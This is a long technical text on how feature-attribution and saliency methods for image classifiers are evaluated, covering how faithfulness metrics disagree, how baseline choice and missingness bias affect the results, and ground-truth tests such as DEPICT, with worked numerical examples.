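This, too, is a test of attribution methods, and passing it is only a minimum requirement. A procedure that seeded a random-number generator with the network's weights and drew a heatmap from the output would pass every time. Hedström and colleagues (2023) found a milder form of this problem: the test favours noisy heatmaps because noise is uncorrelated with anything. One-at-a-time removal is also almost certain to pass, because it measures each effect by running the classifier. Passing would not show whether the effects came from lost information or from strange-looking patches.

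Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that when an experimenter scrambles only some layers, channels with high activity are still likely to contribute strongly to the output. A heatmap may therefore fail the test by staying similar even when the similarity is justified. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) suggested that the result could also depend on the task the network was trained for. For these reasons, Gevaert and colleagues scramble the whole network and repeat the test for each dataset.

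The usual passing threshold doesn't suit a short ranking. Two unrelated rankings of five parts have an average absolute Spearman correlation of 0.42, so a value near 0.4 on one image is not evidence that two rankings are related. An experimenter has to average the signed correlation over many scrambled networks or compare the result with the values expected by chance.

With that correction, scrambling is useful for checking rankings of attributes that a generative model edits, because even an untrained network may respond more to a larger edit. The experimenter can run the same edited pictures through scrambled copies of the classifier and rank the attributes again. If the order is the same, it may reflect the size of the edits. The original ranking could still be right, since a trained classifier can depend most on the attribute with the largest edit, but the ranking isn't evidence that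 it does.

### Do the tests agree?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) examined the tests themselves, using an approach from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. If two questionnaires both measure anxiety, people who score high on one should usually score high on the other. Tomsett and colleagues found that tests of heatmap accuracy didn't agree in this way. According to Gevaert and colleagues, the scores depended heavily on whether the experimenter replaced masked pixels with zeros or random noise, and on whether they removed the most or the least important pixels first.

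Gevaert and colleagues extended the study to 14 attribution methods and eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. They confirmed that the tests seem to measure different properties, and found that results on one dataset, including those of the scrambling test, often didn't hold on another. Methods with stronger theoretical foundations didn't always outperform alternatives that need less computation. They advise running the tests again for each application rather than relying on the method that did best in a published comparison.

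The disagreement also appears when the network and dataset are the same. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, Hooker and colleagues found SmoothGrad worse than a single gradient map. Brocki and Chung ranked it above both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, at least with 20% of the pixels blurred. Cai and colleagues placed it between the two. The experiments differ in their details, but each paper would lead a reader to a different choice of attribution method.

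Later researchers have tried to find out which tests to trust. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) compared tests by how often each gives a faithful explanation a better score than a random one. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2025) studied several tests in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* and concluded that some "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". An experimenter can check a test in this way against rankings known in advance, but a test that works on simple constructed cases may not work on a complicated classifier.

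New tests can introduce new assumptions. In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Tan proposes that the features that most influence a prediction should also most influence its explanation. To measure this, Tan hides random sets of regions, records how much the prediction and the heatmap change, and correlates the two patterns. The experiments used 1,000 pictures with 5,000 masks each.

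An accurate explanation can fail this test. In the four-region photograph, hiding the beak leaves the score at 0.9 because the tail is still visible. With the beak hidden, though, the effect of removing the tail rises from 0 to 0.6, since nothing is left to replace it. The explanation is right to change even though the prediction stayed the same. A low result may therefore indicate interacting features rather than a bad attribution method.

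### Three criteria and three different winners

Even a perfectly repeatable test can measure the wrong thing. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that tests often disagree because they define faithfulness differently, and not because some of them are inaccurate. They prove that each pair of the following criteria can put the same two explanations in opposite orders:

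- **Infidelity** measures how well the importance scores predict changes in the classifier score. The experimenter perturbs the features at random and averages the squared difference between the predicted and the actual change. Low is good.
- **Sufficiency** is the score for the full input minus the score when only the top-ranked features remain. Low is good.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the score for the full input minus the score after the top-ranked features are gone. High is good.

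Their proof is an example with four features, which could be a bird's beak, wings, tail and feet. The full picture scores 20. (Dividing every score by 20 would turn the scores into probabilities without changing any order.) Removing a single part lowers the score by 12 for the beak, 3 for the wings, 2 for the tail and 1 for the feet. With only two parts visible, the score is 1 for the beak and wings, 7 for the wings and tail, 6 for the tail and feet, and 5 for the beak and feet. The table compares three sets of importance scores, using the top two parts of each to calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

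| Importance of beak, wings, tail, feet | Top two | Infidelity (low) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Beak, wings | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Wings, tail | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Tail, feet | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one criterion. Removing the beak lowers the score a lot when every other part is visible, but showing only the beak and wings barely raises it. The wings and tail give the highest score of any pair shown alone. Removing the tail and feet lowers the score more than removing any other pair, because only the beak and wings remain. Revealing another part never lowers the classifier's score, so the classifier isn't especially unusual.

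The importance scores in the top row are exactly the effects of removing one feature at a time. The infidelity test in this example also perturbs one feature at a time, so the test is circular and these scores are certain to get a perfect 0. The same ranking comes last on both other criteria, which shows why a perfect result on a single test is weak evidence for a ranking.

Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all apply to the explanation of a single prediction, so they can be used to judge a feature ranking directly. Averaged over many images, they can also be used to rank attribution methods. A low infidelity score means that the importance scores accurately predict the effects of the chosen perturbations. Good sufficiency means that the top-ranked features are enough to support the classifier's output, and good comprehensiveness means that the remaining features can't support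 it on their own. An explanation that fails one criterion may still pass the other two.

### Choosing a criterion by its use

Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices within each test: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the classifier counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published criteria, including the insertion score, in terms of these choices. A heatmap alone doesn't determine the choices, because a high value could mean that the classifier needs a region, that the region would be enough, or that the score will change by a certain amount.

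One proposal is to justify the choices by the explanation's purpose, its form, and any rules that apply to it. The case study for this proposal concerns loans, not images. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting those reasons with Shapley values.

Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would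 give the applicant no reason to check it.

This counts against the Shapley rule when the purpose is to help people find errors, but it doesn't settle the choice. Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that single effects are always better. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, single effects would give both factors a value of zero, as they did for the cat's two eyes.

Likewise, for image classifiers, sufficiency suits a search for shortcuts like the bird's printed name, while comprehensiveness better suits someone deciding which parts of a bird a camera must capture. Infidelity suits someone who wants to predict the result of further edits, provided the test uses the kind of edits they plan to make.

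A well-chosen criterion can still give a wrong result if the altered pictures are too unlike the classifier's training data. Keeping only the top two regions of a photograph, for example, removes most of the picture and may cause a severe distribution shift. Experimenters may also look at all the results and then choose a purpose that fits the most flattering one. Fixing the purpose, criterion and perturbation before running the classifier prevents this, and reporting results for the other criteria shows readers how much the choice mattered.

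## How much does the choice of baseline change the result?

Changing the baseline can reverse a ranking even when the experimenter knows exactly how the classifier works. Suppose a classifier scores a bird on two brightness values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

score = 2 × beak brightness + 3 × wing brightness.

In one photograph the beak has a brightness of 0.9 and the wings 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.3. Replacing a part with the baseline changes the score by the part's weight times the difference between its brightness and the baseline's.

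| Baseline | Effect of replacing the beak | Effect of replacing the wings |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0 for both) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Dataset means (0.7 for beaks, 0.1 for wings) | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| White (1 for both) | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Random brightness from 0 to 1, on average | 0.8 | 0 |

The beak ranks first with a black baseline, while the wings rank first when the baseline is the dataset means. With a white baseline, the order depends on whether features are ranked by their signed scores or by absolute values.

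The black baseline measures how much of the score comes from a part being brighter than black, while the dataset means measure how much comes from it being brighter than usual. These wings are much brighter than most, but the beak is only slightly brighter. Sarpong and Commey describe the choice of baseline as the question "Compared to what?" and ask researchers to report the baseline along with the ranking.

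For this classifier, the dataset-mean baseline gives the same result as replacing the beak with those of other birds chosen at random and averaging the effects. The two methods can give different results for other classifiers. If a classifier responds to very dark and very pale beaks but not to grey ones, a beak of average brightness may get a score that few real beaks would get.

The baseline also affects which aggregation rules make sense. If each feature is replaced by its dataset mean, birds that are brighter than average and birds that are darker have effects of opposite sign. For a linear classifier these effects cancel, so the signed mean over the whole dataset is exactly zero for every feature. Using the mean absolute value avoids this. If the baseline is black, replacing a part that is already black has zero effect for that image, however large the part's weight.

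### What each filling removes and adds

Real photographs add a further difficulty, because the filling can leave some of the feature in place or introduce something new.

| Baseline | What it removes | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Black | All content that wasn't already black | Hard edges and dark shapes |
| Mean colour | All content that differs from the mean | Hard edges and flat patches |
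| Blur | Fine detail, but not coarse shape or colour | Smudges |
| Noise in place of the pixels | All content | A texture rare in photographs |
| Generated in-filling | Whatever the surroundings don't imply | New objects, or the removed one again |
| Opposite attribute | The present state of the attribute | Evidence for the opposite state |

According to Jain and colleagues, black is popular because inputs near zero seem neutral for a simple model. This reasoning is weak for a network that has bias terms or receives a picture that is only partly black. Zero also doesn't always mean black. Many image pipelines subtract the dataset's mean colour before running the network, so a zero inserted after that step is grey. This may be why Covert and colleagues list occlusion among the methods that set features to zero, although Zeiler and Fergus described a grey square.

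Blurring part of an image introduces less artificial content than blacking it out, but it also leaves more of the original information. Jain and colleagues heavily blurred whole photographs and could still roughly tell what they showed. Blurring a bird's beak may therefore have little effect on a classifier's output because the classifier can still use the beak's colour and outline.

In-filling can leave even more of the evidence in the image. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, consider a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the experimenter removes the background, the generator fills it with snow again, so the background seems unimportant. If the experimenter removes the dog, the generator may fill the gap with more snow and strengthen the evidence for a husky. The paper also shows two very different masks, one scattered and one structured,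 that lead to nearly the same reconstructed picture and would get similar deletion scores.

Specialised generators can make the filling more realistic. *IBO* (2024) describes a diffusion model that fills gaps in microscope images of tissue. More realistic filling doesn't remove the husky problem, since a generator is likely to fill a gap surrounded by diseased tissue with more diseased tissue.

The size of the removed area also matters. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) describes a test in which an image generator redraws the removed area as the classifier's second choice of class. The test removes at most half of the image, because the generator often adds another object when the area is larger.

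An opposite-attribute baseline replaces an attribute with a contrasting one instead of trying to represent absence. Suppose the logit for "cat" is 6 with pale fur, 5 with grey fur and 3 with dark fur. Changing pale fur to dark lowers the logit by 3, but changing it to grey lowers it by only 1. The other 2 come from dark fur counting against "cat". The opposite of glasses is no glasses, but fur colour has several possible opposites, and each may give a different effect.

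The experimenter can also draw the new state at random, and how they draw it can change the ranking. Covert and colleagues describe a version of LIME for tabular data that replaces a category with a different one, whereas drawing from the whole dataset often returns the original. Suppose 80% of birds in the dataset have pale wings and 20% have striped tails. For a bird with both, switching the wings to dark lowers the score by 0.5 and switching the tail to plain lowers it by 0.2. If the new states come from the dataset, the wings change only 20% of the time and the tail 80% of the time. The average effects are then 0.10 for the wings and 0.16 for the tail, which reverses the ranking.

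### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for classifier errors caused by whatever fills the removed areas of an image rather than by what remains of it. They compared this bias in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer by removing squares of 16 × 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

A transformer cuts the picture into squares and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that records the square's content and position. Because its later layers accept any number of tokens, the experimenter can delete the tokens for a region and run the network on the rest without filling in the region. Convolutional networks don't allow this, so the ResNet received images with black squares in place of the missing regions.

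Blacking out half of the squares at random shifted the ResNet's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Most of its wrong predictions already had little to do with the original object when a quarter of the image was missing. The transformer's prediction stayed the same until much more of the image was missing, and when it changed, it was usually to a related class. For the ResNet, filling the squares with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour or random pixels gave very similar results to black. Blur reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

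The bias also changed the ranking of regions. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on each photograph with eight filling colours (black, white and the six brightest mixtures of red, green and blue) and compared the top-ranked squares for every pair of colours. The ResNet's lists agreed barely more than random lists would. The transformer's lists agreed perfectly, but only because its tokens were deleted instead of being filled with a colour.

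A removal test gives better evidence. The researchers removed the top squares from four rankings: the network's own, one from the same type of network trained with another random seed, one from the other type of network, and a random one. On the transformer, removing squares by its own ranking changed the answers fastest, followed by the ranking from the transformer trained with another seed. On the ResNet, all four rankings, including the random one, changed the answers at about the same rate. The transformer's result is partly circular because LIME and the test both deleted tokens, but circularity should have helped the ResNet too.

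Training can remove much of the difference. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on photographs with half of the squares blacked out, its own ranking did best in the removal test. Retraining the transformer in the same way had little effect, which suggests that images with deleted tokens were not very unusual input for the original network.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, found a similar contrast between two ResNet-50 networks. The one with standard training quickly stopped giving the right answer as mean-coloured patches covered the image. The other, trained with more elaborate image augmentation, stayed confident even when the patches covered most of the image. The researchers think it had learned to ignore plain patches. An experimenter therefore can't tell from a network's architecture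 alone, or from how strange an image looks to a person, whether a filling will itself disrupt the network's predictions.

The architecture still matters. Jain and colleagues trained a transformer and a ResNet with the same simple image alterations, and the transformer was less biased even when pixels were blacked out. Deleting the tokens instead of blacking out the pixels reduced the transformer's bias further.

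Token deletion is a good choice for ranking regions when the classifier is a transformer, but it is coarse because it removes every square that overlaps the region.
Deleting a beak ten pixels wide at the corner of four squares removes 1,024 pixels, which may include the eye. The remaining tokens also keep their positions, so the network could in principle respond to the shape of the gap. Token deletion can't isolate a named attribute such as fur colour, because the colour and shape of the fur occupy the same squares.

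### Eleven baselines on ImageNet

Picard and colleagues tested how the baseline affects the ranking of attribution methods, as opposed to the ranking of features. They applied more than 15 methods to over 2,000 ImageNet photographs classified by a ResNet50, and scored the heatmaps by deletion and insertion. (The paper also gives a total of 14,000 heatmaps, which is too few for 15 methods on 2,000 photographs.) They repeated the scoring with 11 baselines of four kinds:

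- A single colour for the removed pixels: black, the dataset's mean or median, or a random colour.
- Noise from a uniform or a normal distribution.
- Material from the photograph itself: its mean colour, or its pixels shuffled locally or across the whole picture.
- A version of the photograph with part of its frequency content scrambled, either the strengths of its wave patterns or their alignment.

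The order of the methods under deletion changed so much between baselines that the researchers thought someone could choose a baseline to favour a particular method. If two methods were equally good and each of 11 independent baselines put one of them ahead at random, at least one baseline would favour a given method 99.95% of the time. Real baselines resemble one another, so the true figure is lower, but readers of a paper that reports a single baseline can't tell whether it was chosen to favour a method.

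Deletion was just as unstable on a vision transformer across nine baselines. This doesn't conflict with the results on missingness bias, because the test replaced pixels and didn't delete tokens.

### Why even a linear classifier favours some methods

Picard and colleagues trace the instability to the scoring itself. They use two propositions about a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel's value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and sums the products.

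With a baseline of zero, removing pixel i from a linear classifier's input lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, the pixel's weight times its value. This drop persists at every later step, so an early drop reduces the deletion area more than a late drop of the same size. The area is therefore smallest when pixels are removed in descending order of wᵢxᵢ. Four methods produce this order. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient-Input, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, give scores proportional to wᵢxᵢ. RISE gives half of wᵢxᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every pixel.

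The second proposition concerns a baseline that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to pixel i changes the score by 0.5 × wᵢ on average, whatever the photograph shows. Picard and colleagues conclude that the best order with this baseline puts the largest weight first, as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do.

That conclusion appears to have the direction backwards. Adding positive noise to a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, and lower scores are better under deletion, so the pixels with the smallest weights should be altered first. In the bird example, noise raises the score by 1.0 at the beak and 1.5 at the wings. Altering the beak first gives an area of 4.425, while altering the wings first, as the gradient would, gives 4.675.

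Even after this correction, no single method can be best under both baselines, because the best order depends on both the weights and the photograph when pixels are set to zero, but only on the weights when noise is added. The same holds for Picard and colleagues' actual experiments, where they replaced the pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. Replacing a pixel with uniform noise has an average effect of wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5), which leads to a third order.

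On a linear classifier, no method can score higher than occlusion that uses the test's own baseline, so the choice of baseline determines which method wins, as in the circular tests described earlier.

### Why insertion looks stable

Insertion rankings on the ResNet changed much less with the baseline than deletion rankings did. This is surprising, because for a linear classifier insertion and deletion rank the same methods highest, so both should depend equally on the baseline.

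Picard and colleagues attribute the stability to distribution shift. They measured how unusual each altered picture was by the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image. Insertion starts with a picture made entirely of filling, and on average 80% of the insertion score accumulated on pictures far from the training data. Most of the deletion score accumulated early, while the photograph was still largely intact.

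Insertion may therefore mainly give high scores to methods that make the image look ordinary again in the fewest steps. A compact block of the real photograph could do this against a black, grey or noise baseline, which would keep the ranking of methods stable without showing that any of them is faithful. Insertion was somewhat less stable on the transformer, so its stability isn't a general property of the test.

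### Removing information without making the picture strange

Picard and colleagues think a good baseline should remove the information in a region and keep the picture close to the training data. They measured removal by how far the network's logits fell. The existing baselines that removed more information also made the pictures less like the training data.

Part of this trade-off may come from the measurements. Hooker and colleagues' retraining experiment showed that a strange patch can lower the logits without removing much information. A baseline that lowers the logits this way would score well on removal and badly on strangeness.

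A picture made only of filling should give no class an advantage, but the ResNet assigned a class with high confidence to several of the plain baselines. Picard and colleagues conclude that what counts as empty depends on the network, and they generate a baseline for each one:

1. Describe an image as a sum of wave patterns, and fix their strengths at the average for the dataset so that the result has some of the statistics of a photograph.
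2. Adjust only the alignment of the waves, written φ, to minimise ‖h(image with alignment φ)‖², where h is the list of numbers that enters the network's final layer.
3. Use the resulting image as the filling.

If the minimum is zero, the final layer's input is all zeros and it outputs only its biases. On the ResNet, this baseline removed more information than other baselines that made the image equally unusual. The images generated for nine networks looked very different from one another, which supports the idea that no single image is blank to every network.

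Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. The method also needs access to the inside of the network, and the built-in constants can still favour some classes. A representation of exactly zero may itself be unusual, because even the smallest representation in the training set could be far from zero.

The experimenter also pastes pieces of the baseline image into a photograph, and those pieces may not be neutral even if the whole image is. Their edges won't match the surroundings, because the baseline image doesn't depend on the photograph. Most importantly, a better balance between removing content and avoiding strange inputs isn't evidence that the resulting ranking is right. The paper doesn't compare its results with a known ranking.

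### Combining both directions of removal

Blücher and colleagues proposed an earlier remedy, which changes the test instead of the filling. They start with an example of three attribution methods ranked in four ways. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels.

| Baseline | Order when the most important regions go first | Order when the least important go first |
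|---|---|---|
| Content from a random training photograph | Integrated Gradients, LRP, plain gradient | LRP, plain gradient, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion in-filling | LRP, plain gradient, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, plain gradient |

Integrated Gradients comes first in two of the tests and last in the other two.

In one study, researchers compared baselines by removing image regions in random order and recording the average probability that the classifier still assigned to the original class. They call this average the R-OMS score and treat a high value as a sign that the altered images are reliable input. The type of filling affected the score most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the choice of network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

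A high R-OMS score is ambiguous, though, because the probability stays high both when the classifier handles the gaps well and when the filling restores the missing object. The husky classifier's probability, for example, would stay high as long as the generator filled the gaps with snow. Picard and colleagues improve on this by measuring removal and strangeness separately, even if the two measures overlap.

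The R-OMS score does help to explain why the two directions of removal disagree. Suppose a harsh filling gives a random order an area of 0.10. Removing the most important regions first can lower this by at most 0.10, so good and bad rankings look alike, while removing the least important first can still raise it considerably. With a gentle filling and a random area of 0.85, the reverse is true. Blücher and colleagues therefore subtract one area from the other:

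SRG = area with the least important first − area with the most important first.

A larger symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is better. SRG reportedly ranks attribution methods consistently across 40 combinations of filling method and other settings.

Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 10 baselines, 12 attribution methods and 14,000 heatmaps, and found SRG as unstable as its two components. They suggest that the earlier test by Blücher and colleagues lacked baselines that remove a lot of information. The cause of the disagreement isn't certain, though, because Blücher and colleagues removed whole regions and recorded probabilities, whereas Picard and colleagues define their scores by pixels and logits.

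The linear bird classifier shows that SRG can't work in general. The table gives its value for both possible orders.

| Baseline | SRG for beak, then wings | SRG for wings, then beak |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Dataset means | −0.40 | 0.40 |

If changing the baseline reverses the features' effects, SRG reverses too. When a classifier adds up the contributions of its features, the areas under the most-important-first and least-important-first curves have the same sum for every ranking, so taking their difference adds no information. SRG can correct for a test whose scores span too narrow a range to separate good rankings from bad ones, but not for baselines under which importance means different things.

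Later work has sometimes used SRG with only one baseline. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method* (2024) uses SRG to compare explanation methods on three convolutional networks, with the photograph's mean colour as the only baseline. The comparison took nearly a billion runs of the networks on 1,000 photographs. More runs make the result more precise for that baseline, but they don't show whether it holds for others.

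*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes filling the gaps by interpolating between neighbouring pixels and adding a little noise. With this filling, the rankings of attribution methods agreed more closely between the two directions, and between tests with and without retraining, than they did with a fixed colour. The outcome therefore depends less on the details of the test, although all the tests could still share an error.

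### Choosing the reference image

When a generator makes the edits, the size of an effect also depends on whether the reference image is the original photograph or its unedited reconstruction.

Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of photographs and 84% of their reconstructions. Its accuracy is 70% when wings are edited out, 78% when beaks are edited out and 82% when tails are edited out.

| Part removed | Drop from photographs | Drop from reconstructions |
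|---|---|---|
| Wings | 20 points | 14 points |
| Beak | 12 points | 6 points |
| Tail | 8 points | 2 points |

Every drop in the first column includes the fixed gap of six points, so the order is the same in both columns, but the relative sizes differ. The tail seems two fifths as important as the wings when drops are measured from photographs, but it is only a seventh as important when they are measured from reconstructions. An experimenter who ignored drops below five points would keep the tail when using the photograph baseline and discard it when using the reconstruction baseline.

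The same reasoning applies to the signed mean of the classifier score, because on every image

photograph − edited picture = (photograph − reconstruction) + (reconstruction − edited picture).

The first bracket doesn't depend on which feature the experimenter edited, so its average is the same for all features tested on the same images. But if the tail is visible only in images that the generator reconstructs badly, the tail's drop will include a larger gap than the other features' drops, and the ranking can change.

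Absolute changes lack this protection. In the next example, one photograph scores 0.3 above its reconstruction and the other scores 0.3 below, so the average gap is zero.

| | Beak, from reconstruction | Beak, from photograph | Wings, from reconstruction | Wings, from photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| Image 2 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Signed mean | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
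| Mean absolute value | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The signed means are the same for both references, but ranking by mean absolute value puts the wings first when effects are measured from the reconstructions and the beak first when they are measured from the photographs. Even if the gap between the references is the same on every image, it can reorder absolute changes when the effects have opposite signs. For example, adding 0.10 to effects of 0.10 and −0.15 gives 0.20 and −0.05, so the first effect becomes the larger in absolute value.

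In Prabhu and colleagues' experiment, ResNet-50 was equally accurate on photographs and their reconstructions, but its score for any one image could still have been higher or lower on the reconstruction. Equal accuracy therefore does not make the two interchangeable as baselines. An experimenter who ranks features by absolute change in score should compare the two scores for each image.

The reconstruction is usually the better reference for measuring an edit's effect, because both it and the edited image have passed through the generator. But if the generator smooths away the fine stripes on a wing, the reconstruction already lacks them, and an edit to remove them has no effect. Comparing against the photograph's score would show the loss. Reporting both the change due to reconstruction and the change due to the edit takes only one extra run per image and lets readers see which is larger.

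Changing only the baseline score shifts every result by the same amount. Starting from generated faces or birds, as Denton and colleagues did, also changes the edited images. The two experiments' results then no longer differ by a fixed amount, and any difference between the two sets of images can affect the rankings.

### Reporting several baselines

The simplest precaution is to repeat the ranking with several baselines. Agreement means more when the baselines tend to fail in different ways. Black, mean colour and random colour all leave flat patches with hard edges, and they biased Jain and colleagues' ResNet in nearly the same way, so agreement among those three can't rule out a reaction to patches. Black, blur and in-filling are a more useful set. Black can exaggerate a feature's effect by adding a strange shape, while blur and in-filling can hide the effect by leaving or restoring the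 feature. If the beak ranks first with all three, neither kind of error alone easily explains the result.

Averaging the results is less informative than listing them. Schinagl and colleagues average every score over black, mean-coloured and blurred fillings in their main comparison of attribution methods, and give the separate results in a supplement. In the bird example, averaging over black and the dataset means gives 1.1 for the beak and 1.35 for the wings. This ranks the wings first but doesn't show that the order reverses between the two baselines. For a linear classifier, the average equals the effect of using a single baseline halfway between the two, which here sets the beak to 0.35 and the wings to 0.05. Averaging therefore still amounts to choosing a baseline, and one that doesn't correspond to any question of interest.

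A ranking that two baselines agree on can still change with a third, or be wrong for all of them. For a linear classifier, if the beak has the larger signed effect with two baselines, it also has the larger effect with any blend of them. This isn't guaranteed for deep networks, so a ranking that holds for black and for grey could fail for a shade in between. Some errors also occur with every baseline. For example, removing parts one at a time gives a low rank to parts that can replace each other.

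When a feature ranks high with the black baseline and low with in-filling, the black patch itself may have raised its rank, or the generator may have redrawn the feature. Looking at the filled images will often show which. But neither inspecting images nor adding baselines would settle the disagreement in the linear bird example, because both effects are exact. The experimenter has to decide whether to compare with a black part or an average one.

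## Do these methods recover a ranking that is known in advance?

Researchers who build a classifier or control its training data can know which features it depends on before they rank anything. They can then test a ranking method by comparing its result with the known answer. Agreement so far has been closest on artificial pictures of coloured shapes. For classifiers trained on ordinary photographs, agreement is weak and uncertain.

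### Building in the answer

The ways of building in an answer differ in how much of the ranking they fix.

| What the experimenter builds | What is known in advance |
|---|---|
| A classifier that adds up named concepts with known weights | The importance of every concept, and so a complete order |
| Training data in which one feature predicts the label | Which feature ought to rank first |
| A trigger planted in the training data | Which region of a picture causes the answer |
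| Artificial scenes | Which pixels show the object, or how the scene looks without one of its parts |

A complete ranking is known in advance only when the model's weights are known. The usual model for this is a concept bottleneck model. One part of the network estimates from the image whether each concept on a fixed list, such as "couch" or "person", is present. A final layer multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds the results. The image can affect the answer only through these estimates, and anyone with access to the network can read the weights.

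### Shuffling objects between captions

Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024), in *DEPICT*, used classifiers of this kind to test a way of applying permutation importance to images. Nobody can shuffle the chairs in a set of photographs, but anyone can shuffle the word "chair" in their captions. DEPICT has four steps:

1. Write a caption for every test image that lists the concepts in it, such as "2 person, 1 couch".
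2. Generate a picture from each caption with a diffusion model, run the classifier on the pictures and measure its performance.
3. Shuffle one concept among the captions, leave the other concepts in place, generate new pictures and measure the performance again.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, average the losses, and rank the concepts by average loss.

Jabbour and colleagues measure performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random positive image than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The importance score is

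importance of concept j = AUROC with the original captions − average AUROC with concept j shuffled.

Suppose four captions read "person, couch", "couch", "tv" and "person, tv". After "person" is shuffled, they might read "couch", "person, couch", "person, tv" and "tv". Two of the four pictures still show a person, and every picture keeps its other object. If the classifier uses people to recognise homes, its AUROC falls. The generator makes the pictures for both the original and the shuffled captions, so this drop doesn't include the gap between photographs and generated images.

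Jabbour and colleagues check two conditions that the generator must meet for the method to work. The first, which they call effective generation, is that the classifier works about as well on generated pictures as on real ones. The second, independent permutation, is that shuffling one concept leaves the others unchanged. They test the second condition with a separate network that detects the concepts. After "couch" is shuffled, the network should get couches wrong, because the pictures no longer match the original list, but still get every other concept right.

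### How closely the rankings agreed

The artificial pictures showed any combination of six shapes, a circle and a rectangle in each of three colours. Each shape appeared with probability one half. The researchers drew a random weight between 0 and 1 for every shape, added up the weights of the shapes in a picture, and labelled the picture positive if the total was above the median. They repeated this with new weights to get 100 classifiers with different known rankings.

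They also used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, and a list of 15 concepts that included people, beds and remote controls. Fifteen classifiers detected whether a photograph showed a home or hotel. For each one, the researchers resampled the training photographs so that one concept matched the label perfectly. Six other classifiers recognised scenes such as workplaces or transportation and were trained without resampling.

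They defined a concept's known importance as its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its estimate, since a concept that hardly varies can't change many answers. The table gives the correlation between this value and the importance scores, with 95% intervals. It includes LIME and GradCAM. GradCAM makes a heatmap from the activity in a late layer of the network.

| Classifiers | DEPICT | LIME | GradCAM |
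|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for shapes | 0.92 (0.90 to 0.93) | 0.73 (0.68 to 0.76) | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) |
| 15 built around one concept | 0.73 (0.59 to 0.83) | 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.30) | −0.10 (−0.23 to 0.03) |
| 6 for ordinary scenes | 0.35 (−0.05 to 0.66) | 0.27 (0.01 to 0.52) | 0.15 (−0.21 to 0.50) |

DEPICT has the highest correlation in every row. On the ordinary scenes, though, its interval includes zero and overlaps almost completely with LIME's, so the experiment doesn't show that it works there or that it beats LIME.

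The shapes are the best test of order, because their weights are spread over the whole range and many are close together. The classifiers built around one concept mainly test whether a method finds that concept, which is easier. Suppose one concept has an importance of 1.00 and the other 14 have 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.14. A method that gets the large one right but reverses the order of the other 14 has a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with the truth. Its Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, is −0.63. The table reports Pearson correlations, so the 0.73 is good evidence that DEPICT finds a dominant concept, as Luo and colleagues' search did with bangs, but weak evidence that it ranks the other concepts correctly. Jabbour and colleagues also compared each method's top k concepts with the true top k, for every possible k, and DEPICT did best for most values of k.

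### When the pictures fail the check

Only three of the six ordinary scene classifiers passed the check on generation. Their AUROC was between 0.05 and 0.13 lower on generated pictures than on photographs. The researchers say in the supplement that they would not apply DEPICT to a classifier that fails this check, but the correlation of 0.35 includes all six. It therefore does not show how well the method works when its conditions hold, and three classifiers would be too few to estimate that.

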